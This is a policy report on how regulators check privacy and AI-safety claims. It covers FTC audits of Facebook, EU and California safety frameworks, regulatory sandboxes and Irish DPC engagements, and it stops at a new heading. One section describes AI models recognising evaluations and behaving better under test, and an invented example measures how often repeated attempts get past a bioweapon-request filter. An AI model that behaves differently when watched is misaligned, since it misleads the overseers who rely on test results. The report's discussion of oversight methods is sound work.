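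PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" from 2015 to 2017, the Daily Herald reported. During part of that period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was collecting Facebook users' data. It did so from 2014 to 2016, affecting 87 million of them, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. EPIC, a privacy group that had campaigned for years for action against Facebook, also notes that the FTC did not charge the company with any violation of the order between 2012 and 2018.

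In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) blames the kind of review that the FTC accepted, in which assessors gave an opinion on statements made by the company's own managers. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that this can be circular, because an assessor can certify a privacy programme on the strength of the company's assertion that it is reasonable. The FTC later alleged that Facebook generally did not screen app developers before giving them large amounts of user data, and only required them to accept its terms. An assessor who picked 20 apps and traced the user data they received would probably have noticed the lack of screening.

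In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order. Under the new order (FTC 2019), the assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook must review the privacy of every new or changed product before launch, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

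Facebook still chose and paid the assessor, this time the consulting firm Protiviti, with the approval of FTC staff and the Justice Department. Protiviti's first report, on the six months to April 2021, was much more critical than PwC's report on 2015 to 2017. Protiviti found that the foundations of a privacy programme were in place but concluded that "substantial additional work is required". The public version leaves out most of the details, so outsiders can't tell how serious the gaps were. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) called the report an objective view and a first step in a long process.

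The better terms probably explain part of the difference, but Protiviti also started after the scandal, when a clean report would not have seemed credible. PwC, too, became more critical once the scandal was public, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

In 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings to argue for a stricter order. Its *Order to Show Cause* also alleges that, before Protiviti's first review period, Facebook had broken its promises to stop giving apps new data about people who hadn't used them for 90 days and to let children on its Messenger Kids app talk only to contacts their parents had approved. In group chats on Android phones, the app failed to check whether all the children's contacts had approval to talk to one another. A reviewer might have found this fault in an afternoon by setting up a test account, but not by reading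 Facebook's policy.

The FTC proposed barring Meta, formerly Facebook, from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it had completely overhauled its approach since 2019 and would have spent more than $5 billion on privacy by the end of the year. In April 2026 the two sides were still in court over whether the FTC could reopen the order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Nearly five years after Protiviti delivered its report, the FTC had not imposed any new obligations based on it.

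### What frontier developers have to write

The closest equivalent to these privacy programmes for advanced AI is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, which results would count as too dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones voluntarily in 2023. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

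In the EU, developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

| | GDPR | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General evidence | Records of processing and other proof of compliance | Safety and security framework | Frontier AI framework |
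| Assessment of one product | DPIA before high-risk processing | Model report for the AI Office | Public report when a model comes out |
| Prior consultation | Yes, if a high risk remains | No | No |
| Responsibility inside the company | Data protection officer | Four separate risk responsibilities | Company describes its own arrangements |
| Publication | Not required | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and reports, with redactions |

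The Code's rules on responsibility improve on the GDPR's. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee risk, the head of research own the risk of a new model, a chief risk officer monitor it, and internal auditors check everyone else. The provider must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

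This arrangement addresses some of the weaknesses that the EDPB's survey found. The person who wants to release a model is less likely to be the one who checks it, and a part-time officer with no budget would not meet the standard. But all four people may still work for a company that needs the release to go well, so a supervisor should ask for an example of one of them stopping or delaying something.

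Safety frameworks also share a flaw with Facebook's first order, in that the company largely sets the terms on which others will judge it. A DPIA has to meet an external standard, since the law determines whether the company has a legal basis for using the data. No law sets a comparable limit on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. The Code requires developers to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, but lets them propose the level. The AI Office should therefore compare developers' thresholds and ask any developer with an unusually lenient one to justify it.

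### The AI Office's first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office now expected providers to have worked out whether the rules covered their models, written the necessary documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

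Asking providers written questions is a sensible way to begin. A provider that hasn't assessed its risks will struggle to hide it, and the AI Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The answers also commit each company to a version of the facts that the AI Office can test later. But a written answer can't show that a safeguard works, and it may be wrong. TikTok, for example, gave Ireland's Data Protection Commission incorrect answers about storing data on Chinese servers.

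### Ways to check a company's claims

**Underlying records.** An authority can ask for the material behind an assessment: raw test results, earlier drafts, objections from staff, and the exact version of the model that the company tested. It needs a legal power to demand these, a rule that companies must keep them, and someone who knows what to ask for. Even the dates can be useful evidence. The Garante found that OpenAI's first draft assessment of its legal basis came almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The main weakness is that the company chooses what to hand over. A senior executive could be required to certify that the file is complete, with personal penalties like those Zuckerberg faces.

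**Inspections.** During the facial-matching inquiry, DPC officers visited two of the department's Dublin offices to examine the registration process, and the department answered their further questions in writing ten weeks later. In November 2025 the DPC also inspected TikTok's offices for its second inquiry into transfers to China. Inspectors need a right of entry and enough technical knowledge to understand what they see. At an AI developer, they could pick a safeguard from the framework, ask an engineer to show it running, and ask to see the last ten occasions when it triggered. They could also interview engineers without the compliance team present. Inspections are good for finding safeguards that exist only on paper, but less good for showing how a model will behave in new situations.

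An independent auditor can spend months inside a company, which few authorities have the resources to do themselves. The auditor needs full access, a clear standard to check against, and protection from pressure by the client. Testing, sampling and independent fact-gathering are expensive. Corporate Compliance Insights' *You settled with FTC, now comes consent decree* says regular outside assessments are widely regarded as the biggest cost of an FTC order. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the US had been trying to do this "on the cheap". For AI, the supervisor should choose the auditor, set its questions and receive its full report. The developer should pay through the supervisor and should not be able to dismiss the auditor.

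**Testing the model.** The supervisor, or experts it appoints, can also test the model directly. They need the version that customers use, another with the safeguards switched off, plenty of computing power, and specialists, whom every authority is short of. The EU's rules provide for access to the model. But a test can show only that a model is able to do something, not that it is unable to. If testers fail to make a model break into a network, the model may be incapable of it, or the testers may be less skilled than a determined attacker.

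### When models recognise a test

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators found nothing wrong in the laboratory, and the fraud came out after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Testers of AI models face a similar problem, because a model can behave differently during a test even if nobody deliberately programmed it to.

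In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this.

Test results can be misleading if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test tasks and breaks no rules in those, but breaks the rules in 2% of the tasks it treats as real. In 1,000 test runs, the supervisor would see about two violations, a rate of 0.2%. The rate with real customers would be 2%, ten times as high.

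Two violations in the 100 runs that the model took to be real are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%, so the supervisor would need many more such runs to estimate the rate from them alone. It also can't be sure which runs to count, because a model may suspect a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

Several methods help when a model may behave differently under test. Testers can build tasks from real customers' requests, so that there are fewer obvious signs of a test. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can try to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. Most usefully, a supervisor can compare test results with records of how the model behaved in real use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. That requires the developer to keep those records, and the supervisor to have a lawful way of reading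 them without exposing customers' private conversations.

### Checking one claim in a safety framework

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains the claim "Our filters block at least 99% of requests for serious help with biological weapons." The details and figures in this example are invented.

The supervisor first has to establish what the claim means. It asks what counts as serious help, who wrote the test requests and in which languages, and whether the figure applies to every product. The developer replies that its own experts wrote 2,000 requests in English and that the filters cover "all consumer products".

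Next, the supervisor asks for the requests and the raw results. Its staff find that 1,500 of the 2,000 requests closely resemble examples the developer had used to train the filters. They then have an independent expert write 300 new requests in six languages. They chose 300 because, if the filters blocked all of them, the supervisor could be about 95% confident that the filters block at least 99% of requests like these.

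| Test | Requests | Blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's full test | 2,000 | 1,984 | 99.2% |
| Requests resembling the training examples | 1,500 | 1,499 | 99.9% |
| The developer's other requests | 500 | 485 | 97.0% |
| Supervisor's new requests | 300 | 279 | 93.0% |

The developer reported its result honestly, but the claim is wrong. Allowing for chance, the true rate for requests like the supervisor's is about 90% to 95%.

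The supervisor then visits the developer and asks an engineer to show the filters running in each product. The filters are off for a group of business customers, who account for 8% of the model's use. The framework's phrase "all consumer products" was accurate, but a reader would not have guessed that it excluded these customers.

Finally, the supervisor considers how the figure applies to someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, a person who made ten attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the filters blocked 99% of attempts, the chance would be about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may ban users after a few blocked requests. So the supervisor asks how many attempts banned users made before they were banned. That number matters more than the 99% figure, and the framework doesn't include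 it.

The supervisor can now tell the developer to correct the claim, extend the filters to business customers or justify excluding those customers, and run another test with requests that are new to the filters. If the check takes two specialists three weeks, it uses 30 working days of staff time, so a 400-day review of a major model has room for about 13 such checks. The supervisor should use them on the claims the developer relied on when it decided to release the model.

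## Running a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority works with a company while the product is still changing, rather than waiting to review a completed risk assessment. The work lasts for a fixed period and follows agreed conditions. The company learns how the law applies to its product, and the authority gets a close look at technology it will later have to supervise.

The regulatory sandbox comes from finance. Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, modelled the idea on clinical trials, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a sandbox in 2016 (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). Start-ups tested new financial products on a small scale under the FCA's supervision. Privacy regulators in Britain, France and Norway later set up their own versions.

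The best-documented sandbox is the one for AI that Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run since 2021. Datatilsynet applies the GDPR, although Norway isn't in the EU. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, analysed the authority's annual reports, project plans, exit reports and seminar transcripts, and interviewed three of its officials between August and October 2024. The study did not include interviews with participants or measure whether the resulting products treated personal data any better. It is therefore good evidence of what the officials did and what worried them, but weak evidence of whether the sandbox worked.

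Datatilsynet ran 16 projects by the end of 2024, most lasting three to six months. The sandbox's budget rose from NOK 3 million in 2020 to NOK 9.2 million (about €900,000) in 2022, when the funding became permanent. At four projects a year, the 2022 budget comes to roughly €230,000 per project, including the cost of publicizing the results.

### What to offer applicants

Before it calls for applicants, the authority has to decide whether to exempt them from any rules. Some financial regulators grant exemptions. In 2004 the Philippine central bank let two telecoms companies try out mobile money before any rules for it existed, and published formal guidelines five years later. An exemption lets a regulator watch real customers use a product that the company could not otherwise test legally. But those customers have less protection, and countries may compete for companies by offering the loosest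 terms.

The GDPR doesn't let privacy authorities suspend its rules, so they can offer only advice. For this reason, France's CNIL calls its programme a "sandbox" and avoids the word "regulatory". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) went slightly further when it opened its sandbox in 2019. It promised participants "some comfort from enforcement action", according to FF News' *ICO opens Sandbox beta phase to enhance data protection and support innovation*. Datatilsynet makes no such promise and can still take action against a participant.

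Privacy sandboxes that offered only advice still attracted many applicants. In Norway, 25 projects applied for four places in the first round and 21 for four in the second. The ICO chose its first ten projects from 64 applicants, according to ITPro's *Heathrow Airport and NHS Digital join ICO sandbox projects*. The FCA accepted 153 of 443 applications in its first six rounds, according to its *Freedom of Information* response of 2026. The privacy sandboxes therefore turned away a larger share of applicants than the FCA's financial sandbox, although they offered much less.

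Regulators in other countries asked their Norwegian counterparts why any business would join a sandbox that offered no exemptions and ended with a public report. One official thought that Norwegians' trust in public bodies, which another country can't easily copy, made open discussion easier.

### Choosing projects

Datatilsynet looks for privacy-friendly projects with public value, from applicants established in Norway who would benefit from taking part. It also wants projects to raise questions that other organisations share, an approach its officials call "helping many by helping one". An applicant whose question matters only to itself gets ordinary guidance instead. The officials exclude clearly illegal projects. An internal committee chooses the participants, and outsiders can't fully see how.

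Of the 16 projects, 13 involved the public sector in some way. The officials hadn't planned this, but they preferred applicants who could commit staff and time, and in Norway those are often large public bodies. An authority that wants start-ups would have to ask less of them or reserve places for them.

The authority also has to choose between mature products and early ideas. Helse Bergen, a hospital trust, brought a finished system that predicted which patients would be readmitted. Because the data flows already existed, officials could give specific advice. The Norwegian Police University College brought an early project called PrevBot, meant to detect adults grooming children in online chatrooms. Advice on an early project is more hypothetical, but the owner can still abandon it easily and nobody has been harmed yet. Datatilsynet deliberately took some of each. A mature product seems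 better for learning how a safeguard works in practice, and an early one for deciding whether anyone should build the product at all.

Grouping projects by subject makes their lessons easier to compare. Datatilsynet prioritized generative AI in 2024, and CNIL has picked a theme for each round, such as digital health in 2021 and AI in public services in 2023.

### Scoping and working together

The participant and the authority choose a few legal questions at their first meeting and plan how to answer them. They need to be selective because almost any AI project raises more questions than a small team can settle in a few months. Datatilsynet usually assigns a project manager for about half of their working time, plus two colleagues, such as a lawyer and a technologist. If the colleagues also spend half their time on it, a project lasting four and a half months takes almost seven months of one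 person's full-time work.

A project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) shows what this work involves. NTNU wanted to know whether public bodies could lawfully use Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read every internal document and email its user can open. The project team mapped 15 typical administrative processes and chose three that other public bodies also carry out: gathering information for white papers, writing meeting notes and handling cases by email. Fifteen users then carefully tidied up their files before receiving full access.

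Copilot still created privacy problems. If a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot gained access to health information without the student's consent. It could also assess the feelings of people in a meeting, which created sensitive information that nobody had recorded before. Datatilsynet recommended that organisations work out the privacy consequences, map the data they hold, and limit the tasks they give Copilot. NTNU decided against fully deploying Copilot.

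That is a good result for a sandbox, because NTNU learned about the problems from 15 users instead of its whole staff, and any public body thinking of buying the same software can read what happened.

In another project, Norway's welfare administration, NAV, wanted to develop a tool that would make predictions about people's sick leave, to help it manage the meetings it holds with them. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV had no sufficient legal basis for using insured people's data to develop the tool, but recommended that lawmakers give NAV a clear one.

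### What to publish

Datatilsynet publishes a detailed exit report on every project, and applicants must accept this before they join. It also runs seminars and podcasts about the results. Without publication, each project would help only the organisation taking part. Publication also lets outsiders see what advice a participant received, which makes favouritism harder to hide.

The argument for confidentiality is that companies will share more if their competitors can't read what they disclose. Ahern lists worries about confidentiality among the reasons companies may avoid the AI Act's sandboxes. Paul and Åm suggest that an authority may also be tempted to tone down its concerns in public to keep participants' trust. The authority could publish its legal reasoning and main findings, and put technical details in a confidential annex.

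A finding is most useful to others when they can apply it without knowing much about the product. Simplifai, a Norwegian company, was developing an AI tool that sorts and archives public bodies' correspondence. Datatilsynet's report explained that a legal basis for using AI to archive correspondence doesn't necessarily allow the developer to keep training the AI on that correspondence. Any organisation with a similar tool can check whether its own legal basis covers training.

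Norway's exit reports are advice, not decisions, so participants can ignore them. Datatilsynet also accepts no responsibility for later GDPR violations. This leaves it free to act, but a customer who sees that a product "went through the regulator's sandbox" may think the regulator approved it. Each report should therefore list what the authority did not examine.

### What went wrong in Norway

The sandbox competed with enforcement for staff. In 2023 Datatilsynet had 68 employees, who handled more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official told Paul and Åm that the authority had to pass up enforcement actions to run the sandbox. The ministry provided extra money, but investigations need the same people who understand AI well enough to advise on it.

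The officials also did not follow up after projects ended. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," another official said. They were surprised that nothing had apparently come of their recommendations on NAV, given the agency's size and political influence. They also thought they were unlikely to take enforcement action against a past participant, because they had so few resources for inspections.

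Checking whether participants adopt a sandbox's recommendations should cost little. The original project plan could set two follow-up dates, perhaps six and 18 months after the project ends, when the participant would have to state which recommendations it had adopted. The authority could publish the answers and check one or two of them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides a sandbox under the AI Act into 29 activities, including monitoring after a participant leaves.

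Officials also began trying to change the law they enforce, which is a more awkward problem. The official who worked on the NAV project said the team aimed to deal with legal barriers to innovation, for example by pressing the ministry for new legislation. In a project on software that tracks pupils' performance, Datatilsynet advised the developers to use a pending amendment to the Education Act to obtain the legal basis they lacked.

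This is defensible, because a privacy authority knows where the law is unclear, Norwegian lawmakers regularly ask for its opinion, and parliament still decides. But what the officials called a barrier also protected the people whose data NAV wanted to use, and those people took no part in the discussions. An authority can properly tell a participant that only parliament can permit its plan. If parliament then asks for advice, that advice should come from staff who didn't spend months trying to make the project succeed.

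### Evidence from finance

Financial sandboxes have run the longest, and some evidence suggests they help the firms they admit. Ahern cites research linking sandboxes to more venture capital investment. One of the studies, by Cornelli and colleagues, found that British firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox. Investors probably see less legal risk in a firm that the regulator has worked with. The extra investment doesn't show that customers were any safer.

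The evidence of wider benefits is weaker. Ahern reports that policymakers gave the World Bank mixed accounts of whether sandboxes had increased competition. Sandboxes cost a lot and help few firms, while an innovation hub, essentially a help desk for companies with new products, can answer many more firms sooner. Allen's 2025 review of a decade of financial sandboxes, as summarised in *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), found little evidence that benefits to participants led to better regulation overall.

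Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that a regulator has to set its learning goals in advance, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms, and have a way to turn findings into guidance or new rules. Norway handled negative results well by publishing the cases in which it found no legal basis. Spain turned findings into guidance. Its pilot AI sandbox, launched in 2022, led to guidelines published in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

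### The AI Act's sandboxes

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. This year's AI Omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, take effect four months after the new deadline. A six-month sandbox project that starts on the deadline to prepare for these rules will therefore end two months after they take effect.

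A participant and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that covers the project's aims, methods and duration. The participant may test the system in real-world conditions, and the authority can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that the participant can't reduce. Data protection authorities must take part when a system uses personal data.

| | Norway's sandbox | AI Act sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
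| Relief from rules | None | No fines under certain conditions; wider reuse of personal data for some public-interest systems |
| Priority | Projects with lessons for others | Smaller firms |
| Exit report | Public | Public only if the participant agrees |
| Legal effect of the report | Advice only | Other authorities must take it into account positively |

Article 57(12) of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal) protects sandbox participants from fines under the Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. If another authority actively helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on the law it enforces, participants are also protected from fines under that law. They must still compensate anyone their tests harm.

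This protection may be worth less than it appears. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin when a company puts a system on the market or into use, and a sandbox project normally ends before then. The GDPR applies as soon as a developer uses personal data, so protection from GDPR fines would be more valuable. But the AI Act states that it leaves data protection authorities' powers unchanged, so it is unclear whether the Act can stop an authority from imposing a GDPR fine.

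The rule on reusing data could matter more. It lets participants use personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose to develop certain systems in the public interest, if anonymised data would not be enough and they meet the required safeguards. An EU agency with a project like NAV's might get further than NAV did. In this respect the AI Act's sandboxes do relax the normal rules, which weakens protection for people who gave their data for something else.

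Participants leave with an exit report that can speed up a later assessment but creates no presumption that their system complies with the Act. Ahern thinks this will make sandboxes less attractive than technical standards, which do create one. She also worries that regulators will interpret the Act differently across national sandboxes and that companies will choose the most convenient sandbox.

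In December 2025 the Commission consulted on a draft of the detailed rules. Under the draft, small firms would take part free of charge, while authorities could recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The rules were still a draft when the EDPS (2026) commented on them in March.

The EDPS launched a voluntary pilot sandbox for the EU's own institutions in October 2025, ten months before its enforcement powers under the AI Act began. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* gives no results from the pilot yet. The EDPS had already found that EU institutions mostly use off-the-shelf AI tools, so much of the sandbox's advice will probably be about using someone else's product safely, as it was at NTNU.

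### What a supervisor could learn from a frontier developer

The AI Act also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. A frontier developer could bring a chatbot or agent built on its own model, but smaller firms would have priority. The sandbox would not cover a model on its own.

Large companies are willing to join sandboxes. Meta joined the ICO's sandbox in July 2024 to explore a system using privacy-enhancing technologies, according to the ICO's *Latest news* page, and left in September 2025, according to the ICO's list of past projects. Fourteen months is a long time in frontier AI, so a sandbox project with a frontier AI developer should focus on a safeguard that will outlast the current model.

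A supervisor with the AI Office's powers can already demand documents and access to a model, so it doesn't need a sandbox for those. But people answering a formal demand tend to provide only what was requested. In a joint project, an engineer may mention a problem that the supervisor didn't know to ask about.

A sandbox could test ways to check the records of what AI agents do without reading customers' private conversations. In an invented example, a developer hides 50 known incidents among 100,000 agent sessions. Reviewers who read 2,000 sessions at random would find one incident on average. If an automatic filter instead picked out 500 suspicious sessions, 40 of which contained incidents, the reviewers would find 40 times as many incidents while reading a quarter as many private sessions. The team could then study the ten incidents the filter missed. A real result of this kind would be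 useful to developers and privacy regulators.

A sandbox is a poor place to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. That decision belongs in the supervisor's ordinary review, and a developer would be tempted to present a favorable exit report as permission to release.

### Helping many with only ten firms

NTNU's experience with Copilot is relevant to every Norwegian public body that uses it. If a supervisor helps one of ten frontier developers, only nine others can learn from it, and some of them will have built their systems differently. The supervisor could instead call a meeting with all ten.

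Publishing the results is also harder with so few firms. The participant's nine direct competitors would probably recognise it even in an anonymous report. A report could also help attackers if it described a weak safeguard in detail. But if the supervisor keeps the findings secret, only one company benefits from several months of free advice and an early view of how the supervisor interprets the law. It would be fairer to invite all the developers to work on the same problem, or to share the general findings with all of them at the same time.

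Sandboxes can still help many organisations, but most of these are businesses and public bodies that use frontier models in their own products. A hospital that wants an agent to book appointments has much the same questions as hundreds of other hospitals. National sandboxes should concentrate on organisations like these and report any faults they find in the underlying models to the AI Office.

### Capture through cooperation

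Regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the companies it supervises, can happen without bribery. An official who helped design a safeguard may hesitate to call it inadequate a year later, because the mistake would be partly their own. Under the AI Act, a company that followed the authority's bad advice in good faith may also be safe from a fine.

The Norwegian evidence on capture is mixed. Paul and Åm think that a habit of friendly discussion could reduce the authority's critical distance, but they did not test this. Officials came to see some legal protections as obstacles, even though most participants were public bodies with no profits at stake. But they also told NAV and the police college that their plans lacked a legal basis. Datatilsynet had banned Norway's COVID-19 contact-tracing app in 2020, so it opened the sandbox with a reputation for strictness to protect, which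 a new AI supervisor would not have.

A supervisor would find it harder to stay independent of frontier developers than of Norwegian public bodies. Frontier developers know more about their models than the supervisor does, they can offer its staff better-paid jobs, and the supervisor will have to deal with the same few companies every year. According to Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, large companies' own reasons for taking part include independent assurance and a chance to demonstrate responsible innovation. A supervisor that has publicly praised a joint project will find it embarrassing to investigate its partner.

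Separating the staff who advise developers from those who investigate them would help. The EDPS is separating its AI Act work from its work as a privacy authority, and an AI supervisor could similarly bar anyone who advised a developer from investigating it on the same subject for two years. This is feasible if the sandbox stays small. Two projects a year on the Norwegian scale would take about 13 and a half months of full-time work, or slightly more than one full-time post. But that time would come from the specialists who also test models, so the supervisor would have to decide which reviews to shorten.

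The plan should also settle what happens if a developer reveals a violation. Engineers will say very little if the supervisor can fine the developer for anything it admits, but the supervisor needs some power to act, or the sandbox becomes an amnesty. A sensible compromise is to let the supervisor order a correction or stop the test immediately, but not fine the developer for what it disclosed itself. Germany already treats companies' own breach notifications in a similar way. The protection from fines should not cover violations the supervisor discovers independently, or an agent that leaves the agreed test and enters someone else's system.

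Even a well-run sandbox is too slow for a developer that plans to launch a product next month. Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles such launches by talking directly with the company, an approach it has called a "quasi-regulatory sandbox".

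## Changing or stopping a product without a fine

Authorities usually impose fines years after the conduct in question. To get a product changed sooner, they can negotiate with the company before the launch or order it to stop. Ireland's DPC mostly negotiates, while Italy's Garante is best known for emergency orders. Both have got AI companies to change their plans within weeks or months.

### How an Irish supervision engagement works

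The Data Protection Commission (DPC) uses the term "supervision engagement" for contact with a company about a product outside complaints and formal inquiries. According to the DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the engagement is voluntary and ideally begins before the company starts using anyone's data.

The DPC's work on ChatGPT Agent followed the usual steps. This OpenAI product can, for example, compare flight prices or book a restaurant table, and it is meant to ask the user before doing anything significant. OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 that it planned to launch the agent in the EU.

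After a briefing like this, DPC staff read the company's risk documents, especially its DPIA. In this case they also asked for a technical demonstration to see the safeguards OpenAI had described.

The DPC then makes recommendations. It told OpenAI to explain the new technology to users more clearly. OpenAI revised the safety and privacy section of its help pages, linked to it from the screens that new users see, and added a warning there to keep an eye on the agent.

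The company then decides whether to launch, wait or give up. OpenAI launched the agent in the EU in July 2025, five months after it first told the DPC about it. The DPC keeps monitoring products after launch, and for some products it requires a report on whether the safeguards work. LinkedIn, for example, had to produce one within five months of starting to train AI models on its members' data.

If a company doesn't address the DPC's concerns, the DPC can ask it to pause, go to the High Court or open a formal inquiry. Because companies face these possible measures, the changes they make "voluntarily" are not entirely voluntary.

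Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The DPC (2026) reports that most of these engagements ended in recommendations. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference in May that AI now makes up a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies and other controllers, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that quarter (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

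The Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, on subjects ranging from security cameras near school toilets to the publication of the 1926 census. The multinational technology sector accounted for 498 of them, and 352 of those directly concerned technology companies. The DPC started 200 of the 352, or 57%, and the companies started the rest, so an authority that waited for companies to make contact would miss many of these engagements. Across all sectors, the DPC held 280 supervision meetings, fewer than one for every four engagements, so most of the work seems to happen in writing.

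### What companies changed

The DPC's annual report describes several AI cases in enough detail to compare them.

| Plan | First contact | Start in the EU | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: train AI on public posts | March 2024 | May 2025 | Clearer notices, easier objections, filters, removal of identifying details |
| Meta: use facial recognition to find scam adverts that misuse celebrities' images | September 2024 | March 2025 | Clearer notices |
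| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | Clearer help pages and warnings |
| LinkedIn: train AI on members' data | March 2025 | November 2025 (planned) | Less data, filters for sensitive content, better exclusion of under-18s, clearer notices |
| Etsy: customer support chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | Link to a help page, clearer retention periods |

In three of the five cases, the companies mainly changed what users read. None of the changes the DPC lists for ChatGPT Agent affected what the agent could do. This fits the wider pattern, since 72% of the supervision staff's decisions involved transparency (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). A clear warning helps people decide whether to use an agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from breaking into someone else's system.

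LinkedIn went further by reducing the kinds of data it would use, shortening the period they would come from, and adding filters to keep out sensitive material such as trade union content. An authority can therefore negotiate changes to the substance of a product, at least when the company can make them and still go ahead with the product.

Some companies had reasons not to disclose their AI. For example, a fraud detection system works less well once fraudsters know about it. Woollacott reports that the DPC answered that telling people afterwards doesn't make up for failing to tell them beforehand. AI developers can likewise argue that filters against dangerous requests work less well once users know about them, but that doesn't justify withholding the details from a supervisor that can keep them secret.

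### Meta's pause

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Users had until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. The DPC raised concerns, with support from Hamburg's authority, and by 14 June Meta had agreed to pause the plan.

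The DPC used the pause to get the other European authorities to agree on a position. In September it asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. The opinion deals with three main questions:

- **Does a trained model contain personal data?** Authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.
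- **Can a developer train on personal data without consent?** It can rely on legitimate interest if it has a lawful and clearly defined purpose, needs the data for it, and people's own interests don't outweigh it. Authorities should consider what people could reasonably expect and what safeguards the developer offers.
- **What if the developer trained the model unlawfully?** An authority can impose a fine or restrict the use of the data. It can also order the developer to delete the data or, if necessary, the model itself.

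Meta sent the DPC new documents in February 2025. The DPC consulted the other authorities and made more recommendations. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta gave users more notice, kept an improved objection form open for over a year, and explained how to make old posts private. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details from the data and for filtering the model's output. Training was due to start on 27 May 2025, more than 11 months after the pause began.

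The law professor Theodore Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, concludes that the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. This seems too generous. The DPC got people a much better chance to refuse, but Meta still planned to train on the public posts of every adult who didn't object, which was the most controversial part of the original plan. The privacy group noyb wanted Meta to ask for consent instead.

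Hamburg's data protection authority still sent Meta a "hearing letter" after the DPC's statement, according to Barczentewicz's *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*. On 23 May a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training, and the Hamburg authority then decided against emergency measures.

The DPC also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked. In May 2025, the DPC expected this report in October. In its annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, the DPC wrote that Meta's report was due once the company had completed a training run with European data. The public therefore has no evidence yet on whether the filters work, although they were part of the reason the DPC let the training go ahead.

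### Taking X to court

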